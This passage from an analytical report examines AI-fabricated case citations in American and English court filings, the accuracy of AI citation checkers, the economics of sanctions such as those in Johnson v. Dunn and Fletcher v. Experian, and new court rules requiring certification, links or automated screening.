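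Missing data caused many of the false alarms. The test excerpts included 132 genuine citations that searches of CourtListener did not turn up. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, flagged 65.9% of them as false. GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and confirmed others through web searches and other sources. A court that relied on the weaker model would have accused people of inventing obscure but real cases.

Even the better precision scores would be lower on ordinary filings. About a quarter of the citations in the dataset are false (1,107 of 4,499), a far larger share than in real briefs. When false citations are rarer, a larger share of alarms come from correct citations.

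Suppose, purely for illustration, that 2% of 10,000 citations are false and that a checker wrongly flags 5% of the true ones. If it catches 84% of the false citations, it will flag 168 of the 200 false citations and 490 of the 9,800 true ones. Only about a quarter of its 658 flags will be correct.

| False citations | True citations wrongly flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5% | 85% |
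| 2% | 5% | 26% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 77% |
| 0.2% | 5% | 3% |

All four rows assume that the checker catches 84% of false citations. The illustrative 5% false-alarm rate is not especially pessimistic. If every alarm in the Princeton test concerned a different citation, the published scores imply that Claude Code wrongly flagged about 6% of correct citations and GPT-5 about 40%.

A checker whose alarms are wrong three times out of four can still save work. In a brief with 20 citations, the checker in the example would raise about 1.3 alarms on average, so a clerk would open one or two cases instead of 20. It would be dangerous, though, if a judge treated an alarm as proof or if researchers counted every alarm as a fabrication. In the example, the researchers would report 658 false citations when there were 200. Courtready's staff avoided this mistake by reading the decisions behind each mismatch.

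### More fabrication or more finding?

A penalty is less of a threat when few fabrications are caught. If half are caught and each leads to a $5,000 fine, filing a fabrication costs $2,500 on average. If one in fifty is caught, the average cost is $100. These figures assume that every detected fabrication leads to the fine, but many lead only to a warning or another lighter outcome.

Better detection makes penalties a stronger deterrent but also raises the number of recorded incidents, so a policy that is working can look like a failure. Suppose people submit 100,000 AI-assisted filings a year, 2% contain a fabrication, and courts record 5% of those, which gives 100 incidents. After a well-publicized sanction, some filers start checking their work, and the share of filings that contain a fabrication falls to 1.5%. Judges and opponents also learn what to look for, and the detection rate doubles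 to 10%. Courts now record 150 incidents a year, although a quarter fewer filings contain fabrications.

Detection probably improved in 2025. Opponents learned that they could recover their costs, and other lawyers could learn this from each published award. Judges had more rulings to draw on when they found a fabrication, and Westlaw has since made those rulings easier to find by adding a heading for the use of AI to its subject index. But nobody has measured how much detection improved. The detection rate would have had to nearly triple to explain the largest estimate of the 2025 rise among lawyers, and whether it did remains a guess. The Mississippi lawyers missed each other's fabrications late that year, which suggests that opponents still checked filings inconsistently.

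The detection rate can also fall. Overworked judges may stop writing about citations that do not affect the outcome, and AI errors may become harder to spot. Hicks describes a test in which briefs written by even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had since set aside, or conceded points unnecessarily. Looking up the citations would not reveal either mistake, so the fall in incidents that Robert reports for 2026 could partly reflect a shift towards errors that people rarely catch.

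Researchers would need random samples of briefs to measure the effect of a sanction. If the samples covered each quarter since 2022, researchers could also use them to distinguish between the two explanations. They would count the confirmed errors to see whether fabrication had become more common. They would then search the docket, the court's list of filings and orders, for each brief with a confirmed error to see whether anyone had noticed it. Those searches would show whether courts had become better at finding fabrications. If 1% of 10,000 briefs contained an invented case and courts had caught the fabrication in ten of those 100, the detection rate would be about 10%, with a plausible range of roughly 5% to 18%. Measuring a change between quarters would take a much larger sample.

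Trackers could help with less work by recording who first noticed each fabrication and when the party filed it. If most of the growth in recorded cases came from opponents' objections, while courts that had always checked every brief saw no increase, it would be more likely that people were catching a larger share of fabrications. If those courts saw the same growth as everyone else, people would probably be filing more fabrications.

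Federal filings are the easiest to audit because one system, PACER, holds them, though it charges by the page. State courts hear the vast majority of American cases, and nobody collects their filings in one place. Free Law Project, the non-profit that runs CourtListener, plans to add dockets and filings from courts in five states.

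## Whether the penalties are large and likely enough to change behaviour

A lawyer deciding whether to check a brief can weigh the time saved by not checking against the risk of a penalty. The economist Gary Becker gave this comparison its standard form in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). In his model, people break a rule when their gain exceeds the expected penalty. For someone indifferent to risk, the expected penalty is its size multiplied by the chance of incurring it, so a 10% chance of a $10,000 fine is as bad as a 1% chance of a $100,000 fine. Raising a fine costs a government almost nothing, while catching more offenders is expensive, so the model seems to favour large, rare penalties.

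The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed research on crime in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Making long prison terms even longer adds little deterrence, while concentrating police where crime is common reduces crime.

These findings only partly apply to careless lawyers. Nagin's evidence mostly concerns people who break the law on purpose, whereas most lawyers who file an invented case have only skipped a check, sometimes without noticing that they were making a choice. The finding about severity also comes largely from long prison terms, and fines for invented citations start so low that raising them could have more effect than lengthening a long sentence. Lawyers are also probably more cautious than the average offender, and in Becker's model, cautious people respond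 more to doubling the penalty than to doubling its likelihood. Nobody has shown that likelihood matters more than severity for lawyers too, though it is reasonable to assume so.

### What courts have imposed

Many known incidents bring the filer no penalty. Of the 50 entries from November 2025 on Charlotin's list, 32 show no consequence or only a warning. Rodriguez cites several such cases. In one, *Strike 3 Holdings v. Doe*, a federal court in California found three nonexistent citations in a lawyer's motion papers and only reminded the lawyer of the rules.

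Rodriguez collected 50 federal cases from June 2023 to November 2025 in which judges considered Rule 11 sanctions against lawyers over AI fabrications. Judges imposed them in 43 cases and used other powers to punish lawyers in two more. These counts don't measure how often courts punish the lawyers they catch, because Rodriguez left out cases that ended in a warning. He also left out pending cases and self-represented litigants.

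Fines on individual lawyers ranged from $250 to $7,500. His tables include 31 cases with a fine, and the median total per case works out at $2,000. In some cases, two or three lawyers shared the total.

| Total fines in the case | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| $250 to $1,000 | 12 |
| $1,500 to $2,500 | 7 |
| $3,000 to $5,000 | 7 |
| $6,000 to $7,500 | 5 |

One of the two $7,500 fines was only a magistrate judge's recommendation. The other, in a Cleveland case, appears to be the fine that the Ohio lawyer suspended in November 2026 had still not paid, and a fine does little to deter someone who can avoid paying it.

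Orders to pay the other side's legal fees were less common but often larger. The eight with a stated sum ranged from $1,485 to $85,567.75, and three exceeded $20,000. The largest was in *ByoPlanet v. Johansson*, where a Florida lawyer had used AI fabrications in four related cases. In March 2026 a federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, possibly a record, according to Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*.

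Small penalties continued alongside these awards. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026) reports that the Tenth Circuit appeals court fined a Maryland lawyer $1,000 in February 2026 and notified the state's disciplinary authorities. A magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility anyway.

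The harshest penalties of 2026 barred lawyers from practising, and included the six-month suspension in *Lnu v. Blanche*, the two-year ban from Mississippi's northern federal district and the indefinite suspension in Ohio. For most lawyers, losing six months of practice in a court would cost more than any fine in Rodriguez's tables. But all three cases involved something worse than one unchecked brief, such as false denials, a second set of fabrications or other clients' complaints. A lawyer who expects to confess at once may not feel threatened by these penalties.

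### Johnson v. Dunn

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), Judge Anna Manasco of the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama deliberately departed from the usual small fines. Frankie Johnson, a prisoner, was suing Jefferson Dunn, the former head of Alabama's prison system. The state had hired Butler Snow, a large law firm, to defend Dunn. In May 2025 the firm's lawyers filed two routine motions, one for permission to question Johnson under oath and the other to make him answer questions and hand over documents. The motions contained five false citations.

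William Cranford drafted the motions and sent them to his supervisors. One of them, partner Matthew Reeves, asked ChatGPT for cases to support two familiar points and added the results without looking any of them up. He returned one draft at about 2:45 on a Sunday morning. Cranford checked the additions for grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed both motions. He did not usually check citations that a supervisor had added. William Lunsford, who led the practice group, never reviewed the first motion. He looked mainly at the facts and headings in the second, and approved it within about fifteen minutes of receiving it.

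Butler Snow already had an AI policy. In June 2023 its general counsel emailed every lawyer to warn that a language model's output could look perfectly researched but be wholly wrong. The policy in that email required lawyers to get written permission from a practice group leader before using such a tool for research, and to check the results fully by traditional methods. Lunsford had never received such a request. The firm repeated the duty to verify in January 2025, when it gave its lawyers Westlaw's AI assistant. Reeves knew about the policy and admitted breaking it.

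Johnson's lawyers pointed out the citations on 15 May, and Manasco issued an order to show cause the next day. Within about three hours, Lunsford asked to miss the hearing, but Manasco refused. The three lawyers admitted what had happened and apologised. Butler Snow then reviewed their filings in 40 federal cases and paid another firm, Morgan Lewis, to repeat the review. Twenty-eight Morgan Lewis lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations and found no other fabrications.

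Rule 11 does not cover motions about the exchange of evidence, so Manasco relied on the court's inherent power, which required her to find bad faith or something equivalent. She found it in all three lawyers because none of them had tried to verify the citations, even though Cranford and Lunsford had not known that Reeves used AI. The firm pointed out that real cases supported the same legal points. Manasco called that a "stroke of pure luck" and gave the lawyers no credit for it.

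Manasco reviewed earlier fines of $500 to $5,000 and decided that another fine would be inadequate. If fines and public embarrassment were effective, she wrote, "there would not be so many cases to cite". She also thought fines and embarrassment had little effect when a client kept the lawyer after learning of the misconduct, as Alabama had done with Lunsford. She wanted a sanction strong enough to make this misuse of AI "unprofitable".

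The judge publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She gave them ten days to send her order to every lawyer in their firm, and to the client, opposing lawyers and judge in each of their pending cases. She did not penalise the firm because it had taken reasonable precautions. Because of the Morgan Lewis review, she concluded that she did not need to suspend the lawyers from practising in the district.

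The lawyers' conduct is hard to explain as a calculation that breaking the rules would benefit them. They had database subscriptions, repeated warnings and valuable reputations, and could have looked up five citations in minutes. The threat of a larger fine might have made Reeves check. Cranford had no particular reason to suspect a partner's edits, so the threat would have influenced him only if he had connected those edits with the fines for AI fabrications.

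### Fletcher v. Experian and Ayinde

Seven months later, in an opinion by Elrod (2026), three judges of the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit complained that the problem was growing but still imposed a small fine. In that case, *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, a Dallas lawyer named Heather Hersh had filed a brief containing 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. The brief was part of an appeal against sanctions of about $33,000 on a colleague and their firm for suing without investigating the claim.

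When the judges asked for an explanation, Hersh replied that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases, and did not mention AI. The judges did not believe her and sent more questions, including one that asked directly about AI. Hersh named several legal databases as her sources and said she had used AI only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The judges searched the case summaries in the free databases, could not find the quotations, and concluded that AI had written much or all of the brief. They fined her $2,500. She might have avoided the fine by being candid, according to Legal Newsline.

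The Fifth Circuit had earlier considered a special rule on AI but dropped it after concluding that existing rules were enough to deter misuse. Elrod now wrote that the problem was "getting worse—not better". Yet Hersh's fine was half the one in *Mata*, even though she filed her brief more than two years after that case and misled the court when it questioned her.

Lawyers can also use past decisions to estimate the penalty for a fabrication. In *Kattom v. Bondi* (2026), decided a month after *Fletcher*, a lawyer proposed a $1,000 penalty for himself, citing his remorse and other mitigating factors.

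The English courts can impose a heavier penalty, since contempt of court can lead to prison. In June 2025 the High Court of Justice considered *Ayinde* together with *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*. Legal IT Insider's *UK High Court issues guidance on baseline expectations for practitioners using GenAI* (2025) reported that Haringey Law Centre had represented Ayinde, with a solicitor leading the case and a paralegal assisting. When the fictitious cases came to light, the solicitors called them "cosmetic errors", and the first judge attacked that description, New Law Journal reported.

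The High Court decided against contempt proceedings, but it told law firm partners and heads of barristers' chambers to take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone understood their duties when using AI. New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports that judges in future hearings of this kind can be expected to ask whether partners and heads of chambers had done so. The number of known cases kept rising in Britain after *Ayinde* and in America after *Johnson*.

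### What the number of cases can prove

Sanctions cases show that earlier sanctions failed to deter some lawyers, but not how many others they deterred. Lawyers who read about *Mata* and began checking their citations do not appear in a collection of these cases, however many there are. The evidence therefore does not fully support Manasco's inference from the number of cases that fines were not working, or Rodriguez's similar conclusion that the sanctions regime "has failed to deter" lawyers.

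Lawyers had also seen few sanctions when they wrote the briefs Manasco had in mind. Rodriguez's tables contain only four Rule 11 sanctions from before 2025, and eleven from before 7 May 2025, when Cranford filed the first motion. None of the eleven included a fine above $5,000. Courts had barely begun steady enforcement, so it was too early to judge its effect.

Manasco's reasoning would also imply that her own sanction, disqualification, does not deter lawyers. Courts decided 26 of Rodriguez's 50 cases in the four months after her order, and known incidents involving American lawyers rose by 74% from 2025 to October 2026. Lawyers may have filed some of the briefs in those cases before her order, and growing use of AI may explain some of the increase, but both objections apply equally to the fines she dismissed as a deterrent.

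The count shows that a few well-publicised fines did not end the problem. In that sense, Manasco was right to call modest fines "insufficient deterrents", and a judge could reasonably want stronger sanctions even if fines had already halved the rate of fabrication. But whether harsher penalties would work much better depends on what lawyers gain by not checking and what they expect to lose.

### What an unchecked brief costs

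Suppose a lawyer can save $1,500 of time by filing an AI-researched brief without checking it. The brief has a 22% chance of containing an invented case, someone has a 25% chance of noticing it, and the court then has a 50% chance of imposing a fine. Multiplying these gives a 2.75% chance of a fine. A $5,000 fine therefore costs the lawyer about $138 on average, less than a tenth of the saving. The fine would have to be about $55,000 ($1,500 / 0.0275) for its average cost to equal the saving.

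Only the 22% comes from a measurement, and it applies to 20 citations from an old version of ChatGPT, assuming that the errors are independent. The $1,500 (five hours at $300 an hour), the 25% and the 50% are guesses. For comparison with the 50%, 18 of the 50 entries in the November sample, or 36%, ended in something more than a warning. The $5,000 comes from *Mata*. With Rodriguez's median of $2,000 instead, the expected fine is only $55.

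The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Average cost of a $5,000 fine | Fine needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $138 | $55,000 |
| Others notice 5% of fabrications | $28 | $273,000 |
| Others notice 75% of fabrications | $413 | $18,000 |
| Every fabrication that someone notices leads to a fine | $275 | $27,000 |
| The brief has a 1% chance of a fabrication | $6 | $1.2 million |
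| The brief has a 74% chance of a fabrication | $463 | $16,000 |
| Checking costs $150 | $138 | $5,500 |

Better AI tools weaken the threat of a fine because they make fabrications less likely. If each brief had a 1% chance of containing one, no realistic fine would make an hour of checking financially worthwhile. But there would also be far fewer fabrications to prevent, so the $1.2 million figure overstates the problem.

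The cost of checking may matter most. Reading 20 decisions could easily take five hours, but looking them up to see whether they exist might take only half an hour, or $150 of time. The expected fine of $138 is nearly as much. Existing fines may therefore be almost large enough to make lawyers confirm that cases exist, but far too small to make them read every decision to check that the filing describes it accurately.

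The incentive to skip checking also depends on how the lawyer is paid. A lawyer who bills by the hour can usually charge the client for checking, and so saves little by skipping it, while one working for a fixed fee or a share of the winnings earns nothing extra for the time. Plaintiffs' lawyers often work for a share, which may be one reason Pfefferkorn found more of them than defence lawyers among those caught.

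Damage to reputation can change this result, because a lawyer may lose clients if someone notices the fabrication, whether or not the court imposes a fine. The chance of someone noticing is 22% × 25%, or 5.5%. If the lawyer would then lose about $25,000 in business, that risk and the expected $138 fine would together make checking worthwhile. A partner at a large firm could easily lose more. Butler Snow's outside review of 2,400 citations probably cost more than any fine in Rodriguez's tables.

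But some lawyers lose little business after a sanction. Alabama's attorney general still called Lunsford the office's "counsel of choice" at the hearing, and someone who hires a local lawyer for a divorce or an injury claim may never see a federal sanctions order. Self-represented litigants have no professional reputation to lose, and judges fine them less readily, so their expected penalty could be close to zero.

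The risk also adds up across briefs. With the starting figures, a lawyer who files 30 unchecked briefs in a year has an 82% chance of having at least one fabrication noticed. A lawyer who considers only the next brief will underestimate this risk. Even so, filing all 30 unchecked would save time worth $45,000 and lead to about $4,100 in fines on average, so only the loss of reputation or the licence could make the habit unprofitable.

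The assumed detection rate of 25% may well be too high. Vaquill counted 207 incidents involving American lawyers in 2025. If people noticed a quarter of fabrications and courts recorded all of those, lawyers filed about 830 briefs with fabrications that year. If 22% of unchecked AI-researched briefs contained one, lawyers filed only about 3,800 such briefs nationwide. That would be very few, given how many lawyers were using chatbots for research. Unless nearly all of them checked their work, people probably noticed far fewer than a quarter of the fabrications, or courts left many of them unrecorded. At a detection rate of 2.5%, a $5,000 fine would cost the lawyer about $14 on average.

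### Whether punished lawyers do it again

A sanction might reform the person who receives it even if it does not influence other lawyers, but the evidence on this is thin. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers with more than one known case, roughly one in twenty of those in the sample. That is a much higher rate than for lawyers in general, but these lawyers had already used AI without checking it. The count also does not separate fabrications filed before a punishment from those filed after it.

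Rodriguez's tables include several lawyers who repeatedly made bad filings. One in Indiana cited nonexistent cases in three briefs, the Florida lawyer in *ByoPlanet* did so in seven filings, and the plaintiff's lawyers in *Mattox*, an Oklahoma case, submitted eleven documents with false citations or quotations. These cases are little evidence that sanctions fail to deter some people, because the judges punished each series of filings as a whole, and the cases show little about what the lawyers did after the penalty.

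There is better evidence that a first warning can fail. Ralph Artigliere, a retired Florida judge, and William Hamilton, a law professor, describe one example in *Reasonable or Overreach?* (2025), a paper on proportionate penalties. Michael Wilner, the retired judge who almost repeated fake citations in an order, first questioned two authorities in the brief. The lawyers removed those two and resubmitted the brief with the other fabrications still in it. Kathleen Wilson, one of the lawyers in the Mississippi fee dispute, filed new fabrications after apologising for the first ones. Neither judge had yet imposed a penalty, so a fine might have worked where a warning did not.

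A researcher could compare the later filings of lawyers whom courts fined with those of lawyers whom courts only warned. The comparison would have to allow for judges fining the worst offenders, who might be more likely to reoffend anyway. It would also need an audit like the Morgan Lewis review, since a sanctioned lawyer could file more fabrications without anyone noticing.

Some sanctions make it more likely that later fabrications will be caught. The judge in *ByoPlanet* ordered the lawyer to attach the sanctions order to every complaint he files in that district for two years. A federal court in Pennsylvania ordered another lawyer to do the same when joining any new case. These requirements embarrass the lawyer and give each new opponent and judge a reason to check the citations. For a lawyer who has already ignored a warning, that may be more effective than another $1,000 fine.

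### Should penalties be harsher?

Several judges agree with Manasco that fines have been too low. A federal magistrate judge in Washington State wrote in November 2025 that financial sanctions had not deterred lawyers enough, and one in Indiana had said much the same in May. Rodriguez argues that lawyers must lose more from misconduct than they gain, and proposes amending Rule 11 partly to allow larger payments. The calculation above supports him on the financial point. Unless detection is very likely, the expected cost of a typical fine is well below what a lawyer saves by skipping a check.

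Artigliere and Hamilton think Manasco went too far. In their view, Reeves was clearly at fault, but Cranford and Lunsford had reason to trust an experienced colleague, and a missed check differs from an attempt to deceive. The motions stated the law correctly, and the other side lost only the time spent exposing the fake citations. They also point to milder outcomes in similar cases. Wilner made the two law firms pay but declined to punish or name the individual lawyers. Five days before *Johnson*, a bankruptcy judge in Illinois imposed a $5,500 fine and a training course.

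They propose that judges rate four things as high, medium or low: the harm done, each lawyer's culpability, how well the lawyer corrected the problem, and the need for deterrence. Removal from a case would require high ratings on several of these. They also worry that severe penalties will discourage lawyers from using valuable tools. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas who did not write the Rule 11 survey, told MIT Technology Review that many judges had overreacted.

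Their argument rests partly on the small number of known incidents among millions of filings and on their claim that people catch the errors before they damage a case. Nobody can verify that claim for errors that no one caught, and it is false for at least one known error. Rodriguez describes a Georgia divorce case, *Shahid v. Esaam*, in which the trial judge signed an order, prepared by the husband's lawyer, that relied on two fake cases. The wife had to appeal to have the order set aside. The lawyer then cited eleven more fake or irrelevant cases in the appeal and received a $2,500 penalty.

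Artigliere and Hamilton make a stronger case about fairness than about deterrence. Cranford was less blameworthy than Reeves, and giving them the same punishment seems harsh. But Cranford was the last person who could have stopped the false citations from reaching the court. If judges excuse signers who trust a partner, signers have less reason to check a partner's work. At the hearing, Butler Snow said it needed to make clear to junior lawyers that they must verify what they sign, even when a senior lawyer has sent it.

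Severe penalties could also make lawyers less willing to confess. Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed 100 recent American cases from Charlotin's list that involved lawyers. Serious consequences were much less common when lawyers admitted the problem promptly, and more common when they misled the court, blamed others or repeated the errors. Lawyers who confess early may also have made smaller mistakes, so candour may not explain the whole difference. But if a first mistake led to disqualification however the lawyer responded, a lawyer who discovered a fabrication after filing would have more reason to keep quiet. Lighter penalties for early confession avoid this problem, but they also weaken the deterrent against a first offence.

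The legal writer Bryan Garner takes a position between the two camps in *Bryan Garner on the discipline of getting caught*. He argues that personal fines and damage to a lawyer's name focus attention as decades of advice never did. He expects few lawyers who have paid a sanction to skip the check again, but acknowledges that no survey shows whether the profession as a whole has become more careful. He compares sanctions to speed cameras, which make drivers careful only as long as they keep catching people.

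Garner also describes a court where the chance of getting caught is high. Law clerks for Guido Calabresi, a federal appeals judge, start work on every brief by checking whether its citations are accurate and support the argument. If every court did this, caught every invented case and always imposed a fine, the break-even fine in the calculation above would fall from $55,000 to about $6,800, which is within the range that judges already impose.

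## Checks that act before a document is filed

A court that can stop an invented citation as the document arrives does not have to rely on an opponent or a clerk noticing it later. Most of the rules that courts have adopted so far instead make the filer sign another statement, for instance that the citations are real. A careless person can sign it without checking anything, and still risks a penalty only if someone notices. Other measures change what filers have to do. If every citation needs a link to the decision, for example, the filer has to find the decision first, and a clerk can see that a link is missing without suspecting anyone of misconduct.

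### Disclosing the use of AI

American judges have issued more than 100 orders on AI in filings, ranging from bans to disclosure requirements, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* One judge in the Southern District of New York requires parties to disclose any use of generative AI in preparing a filing (Yeary, 2026). The Shawnee County District Court in Kansas requires the disclosure on the first page. Its rule, *DCR 3.125 Pleadings Using Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, also requires filers to certify that they checked the AI-generated material against printed law reports, traditional databases or another reliable source.

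The *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*, issued by one judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, goes further. Every filing must state whether anyone used generative AI, and everyone who helped draft it must sign. If anyone did use AI, each drafter must certify that a person reviewed the AI-drafted text and that the citations lead to real authorities. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports that a litigant challenged what appears to be this order, arguing among other things that it amounted to "legislating from the bench". The judge found no merit in the arguments.

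Disclosing AI use takes a filer only a few minutes and could help judges and opponents decide which briefs to check. Disclosure is most useful when few filers use AI. In Texas, where 62% of lawyers now use it, honest disclosures could appear on most briefs and would then do little to show which ones to check.

Some of the riskiest briefs would also carry no disclosure. The Louisiana lawyer who did not realise that Westlaw Precision included AI-assisted research could have stated in good faith that no AI was used. A lawyer interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* called disclosure orders "vague and unenforceable" because people disagree about whether a spell checker counts as generative AI.

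The most useful part of the Colorado order may be that everyone who helped with the draft must sign. Many sanctioned lawyers blamed a paralegal, a clerk or a hired lawyer for the fabrications. Under the order, these helpers must answer a direct question about AI before the brief is filed, and the lawyer in charge sees the answer.

### Promising that the citations are real

Florida has replaced disclosure of AI use with a promise about citations. Several of its judicial circuits had issued their own AI orders, which the Supreme Court of Florida considered reasonable but too varied. The court's *In re* (2026), an order and opinion of 28 May, set one statewide rule. Anyone who signs a filing now represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Trial courts may no longer require disclosure of AI use or impose their own certification requirements, though they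 can still warn people about AI. A judge who finds the promise false can reprimand the signer, strike the document, dismiss the case, order costs or hold the signer in contempt, after giving notice and a chance to respond.

Texas plans to require a similar promise that also covers quotations and holdings. Under the Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026), signers would represent that they had reviewed the filing and "verified its accuracy". The State Bar of California has proposed a duty that would apply only to lawyers, according to Demir.

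| Rule | Duty | Who must comply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, Rule 2.515 | Represent that the authorities exist and are accurately cited | Lawyers and self-represented litigants | In force since 15 June 2026 |
| Texas, Rule 13 and a matching appeal rule | Represent that the signer has verified the filing, including that citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | Lawyers and self-represented litigants | Preliminary approval on 26 June 2026 |
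| California, professional rule on candour | Verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate | Lawyers | Still a proposal in October 2026 |
| Tenth Circuit appeals court | Certify that a human has verified every authority and quotation | Lawyers and self-represented litigants | Applies from the start of 2027 |

The Supreme Court of Texas took comments on its rule until 1 September and expected it to take effect on 1 October, but reserved the right to change the text. In early September, the court's list of orders, *Rules Advisories*, still showed only the preliminary approval, and Demir called the rule a proposal in October. Anyone filing in Texas may want to check for a final order. California's proposal would not cover self-represented litigants, who account for about 60% of American incidents.

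In *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule*, Black (2026) objects that rules such as New York's new Part 161 are redundant. Part 161 requires people who use AI in New York's courts to understand the tool's limits and keep fictitious authorities out of their filings. Black, a lawyer who works for the legal software company 8am, thinks competent lawyers have always had to do this, and would keep educating lawyers and penalising the negligent ones.

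Black is right about what a competent lawyer should do, but the new wording changes what a judge has to find. In Florida and Texas, signers vouch for the general merits of a filing only to the best of their knowledge. The promise about citations has no such limit, so a lawyer who sincerely believed an invented case was real has still broken it. A subcommittee had suggested reaching this result by counting wholly fictitious citations as bad faith, according to the *SCAC Meeting Agenda* (2026) of the Supreme Court Advisory Committee, which advises the Texas court. The court's draft instead makes the false promise a violation in its own right, but requires proportionate sanctions. A judge must try a milder sanction, or explain why one would not be enough, before striking a filing, dismissing a case or holding anyone in contempt.

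The Tenth Circuit's rule also threatens a party's case. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) reports that the court will be able to treat the affected issue as waived, which means the party loses that argument. It can also strike the document, dismiss the appeal or impose a financial penalty. The threat of waiver matters to people who have no law licence to lose. In *Fletcher*, by contrast, The Texas Lawbook reports that the side whose brief contained 16 fabricated quotations still got the original sanctions order thrown out and another chance to argue its case.

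A certificate helps most when the person signing it does not know that AI invents cases and reads the certificate first. It helps much less when a lawyer pastes the same text into every filing. Butler Snow's lawyers already had a written duty to verify AI output when they filed the false citations in *Johnson v. Dunn*. A certificate also can't stop someone who is prepared to mislead the court. The Fifth Circuit once proposed making lawyers certify that they had used no generative AI, or that a human had checked everything it produced. Heather Hersh, who told that court's judges in *Fletcher* that AI had only helped to organise her arguments, could presumably have signed that certificate too. The Texas Lawbook carried an objection that the proposal was largely redundant and would invite side disputes, and the court dropped it.

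No court appears to have measured how many filings contained invented citations before and after it adopted one of these rules. The closest evidence, which is discouraging but weak, comes from the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas. It already had a local rule on AI when it announced a revision to take effect in December 2025. The court had seen "an increasing number" of filings with unchecked AI material, according to Snell & Wilmer's *Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI Related Local Rule*, but growth in AI use alone could explain that increase. The Texas subcommittee expected in January 2026 that incidents would decline as lawyers learned the risks. By late May it had counted at least seven new cases in the state's appeal courts since February. Those cases explain why the committee wanted a rule, but they don't show whether one would work, because the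 state's courts had not yet tried one.

Florida would be a good place to test whether promises reduce fabrications, because its rule took effect statewide on one day, 15 June. In circuits that had no AI order before then, filers had to make a promise for the first time. In others, the new rule replaced existing disclosure or certification orders. A researcher could check random samples of briefs filed before and after that date in both sets of circuits. If promises work, fabrications should have fallen more in the circuits that had no earlier order.

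### Requiring a link or a copy

A court could require each citation to link to the decision in a public or commercial database. This would counter most of the causes that sanctioned lawyers have described. People who don't know that AI invents cases would find out when they couldn't find a case to link to, whatever the source of the citation. If lawyers in a hurry skipped the search, the court could see that the link was missing.

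A link to an independent database is much harder to fake than an attached copy, because the filer supplies the copy's text. When the judge in *Mata* demanded copies, the lawyers submitted text that ChatGPT had made up. A copy may still be the only option when no free version exists.

Links can also fail to expose an invented case. Someone could ask an AI tool to add them and never open any. Software that builds links from volume and page numbers can also link an invented case name to the real decision on that page, as Westlaw and Lexis have both done. The rule would therefore also need a clerk or a program to compare the case name in the brief with the name on the linked page.

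Suppose finding the 20 decisions cited in a brief takes $150 of a lawyer's time. If 22% of briefs would otherwise contain an invented case, a link requirement costs about $680 for each such brief it stops. If only 1% would, it costs $15,000. These figures assume that no lawyers were already looking up the cases they cite. Those who were would spend only the extra time needed to paste in the links. For comparison, Rodriguez cites a case in which a federal court in Puerto Rico approved fees for about 253 hours of lawyers' work connected with filings that contained fictitious citations. A link requirement is good value while invented cases are common, but it becomes harder to justify as AI tools improve and invent fewer of them.

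### A 20-citation brief under a link rule

Suppose an AI tool drafts a brief with 20 citations, 15 of them correct. The other five each contain one of the errors that Liu and colleagues found in real filings. The lawyer has to add a link to every case before filing the brief.

| Citation | What the lawyer finds | Does the link rule stop the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | No decision | Yes |
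| Wrong case name for the citation number | A different case | Yes, if someone compares the names |
| Wrong page number | The right case | No |
| False quotation | The right case | No, unless someone searches for the words |
| Misrepresented authority | The right case | No, unless someone reads the decision |

A Pennsylvania lawyer cited "Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs." with a Westlaw number belonging to *Dolberry v. Jakob*. A link would have opened *Dolberry*, and anyone who read the title would have seen that the name was wrong. But a link would only have led to the genuine decision when one plaintiff quoted *Chambers v. NASCO*, a well-known Supreme Court case, for words that are not in it, or when a brief cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a point about defamation that the decision does not address.

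The lawyer in the example removes two citations, but the brief still reaches the court with three errors. The rule would make these remaining errors easier to detect, because an opponent could open the linked decision and search for the quotation in seconds.

With the best version of GPT-4o, the chance that the filed brief contained an invented case would fall from 22% to nearly zero, or to about 2% if one filer in ten added links without opening them. But at least 42% of the matters on Charlotin's list in October 2026 included a misrepresented authority, so they would still have involved a faulty filing even if links had removed every invented case. Links might not have stopped any of the errors in *Fletcher*, which were false quotations and misstatements. Some filers might replace an invented case with a real one that does not support the argument, especially if they ask the same AI tool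 for a substitute.

A stricter rule could require the filer to attach the quoted passage from the decision with the words marked, as one sanctioned Texas lawyer now demands from staff. This would stop most false quotations, because the filer would have to find the words in the decision. It would take longer, and a marked passage could still be misleading out of context. In a milder version, a judge ignores incomplete citations. Liu and colleagues note that in 2024 a federal court in Ohio warned a lawyer that it would disregard case citations without exact page references. The court can apply that sanction without establishing who used AI or what they intended.

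### Screening by the court

A court could run the search itself. When someone submits a brief electronically, software would extract the citations, look them up and compare the case names. Florida has a statewide filing portal, where one program could cover many courts. Filers would have nothing extra to do unless a citation failed to match, so screening would be less work for honest filers than adding links. The court would pay for the software and for staff to handle disputed results.

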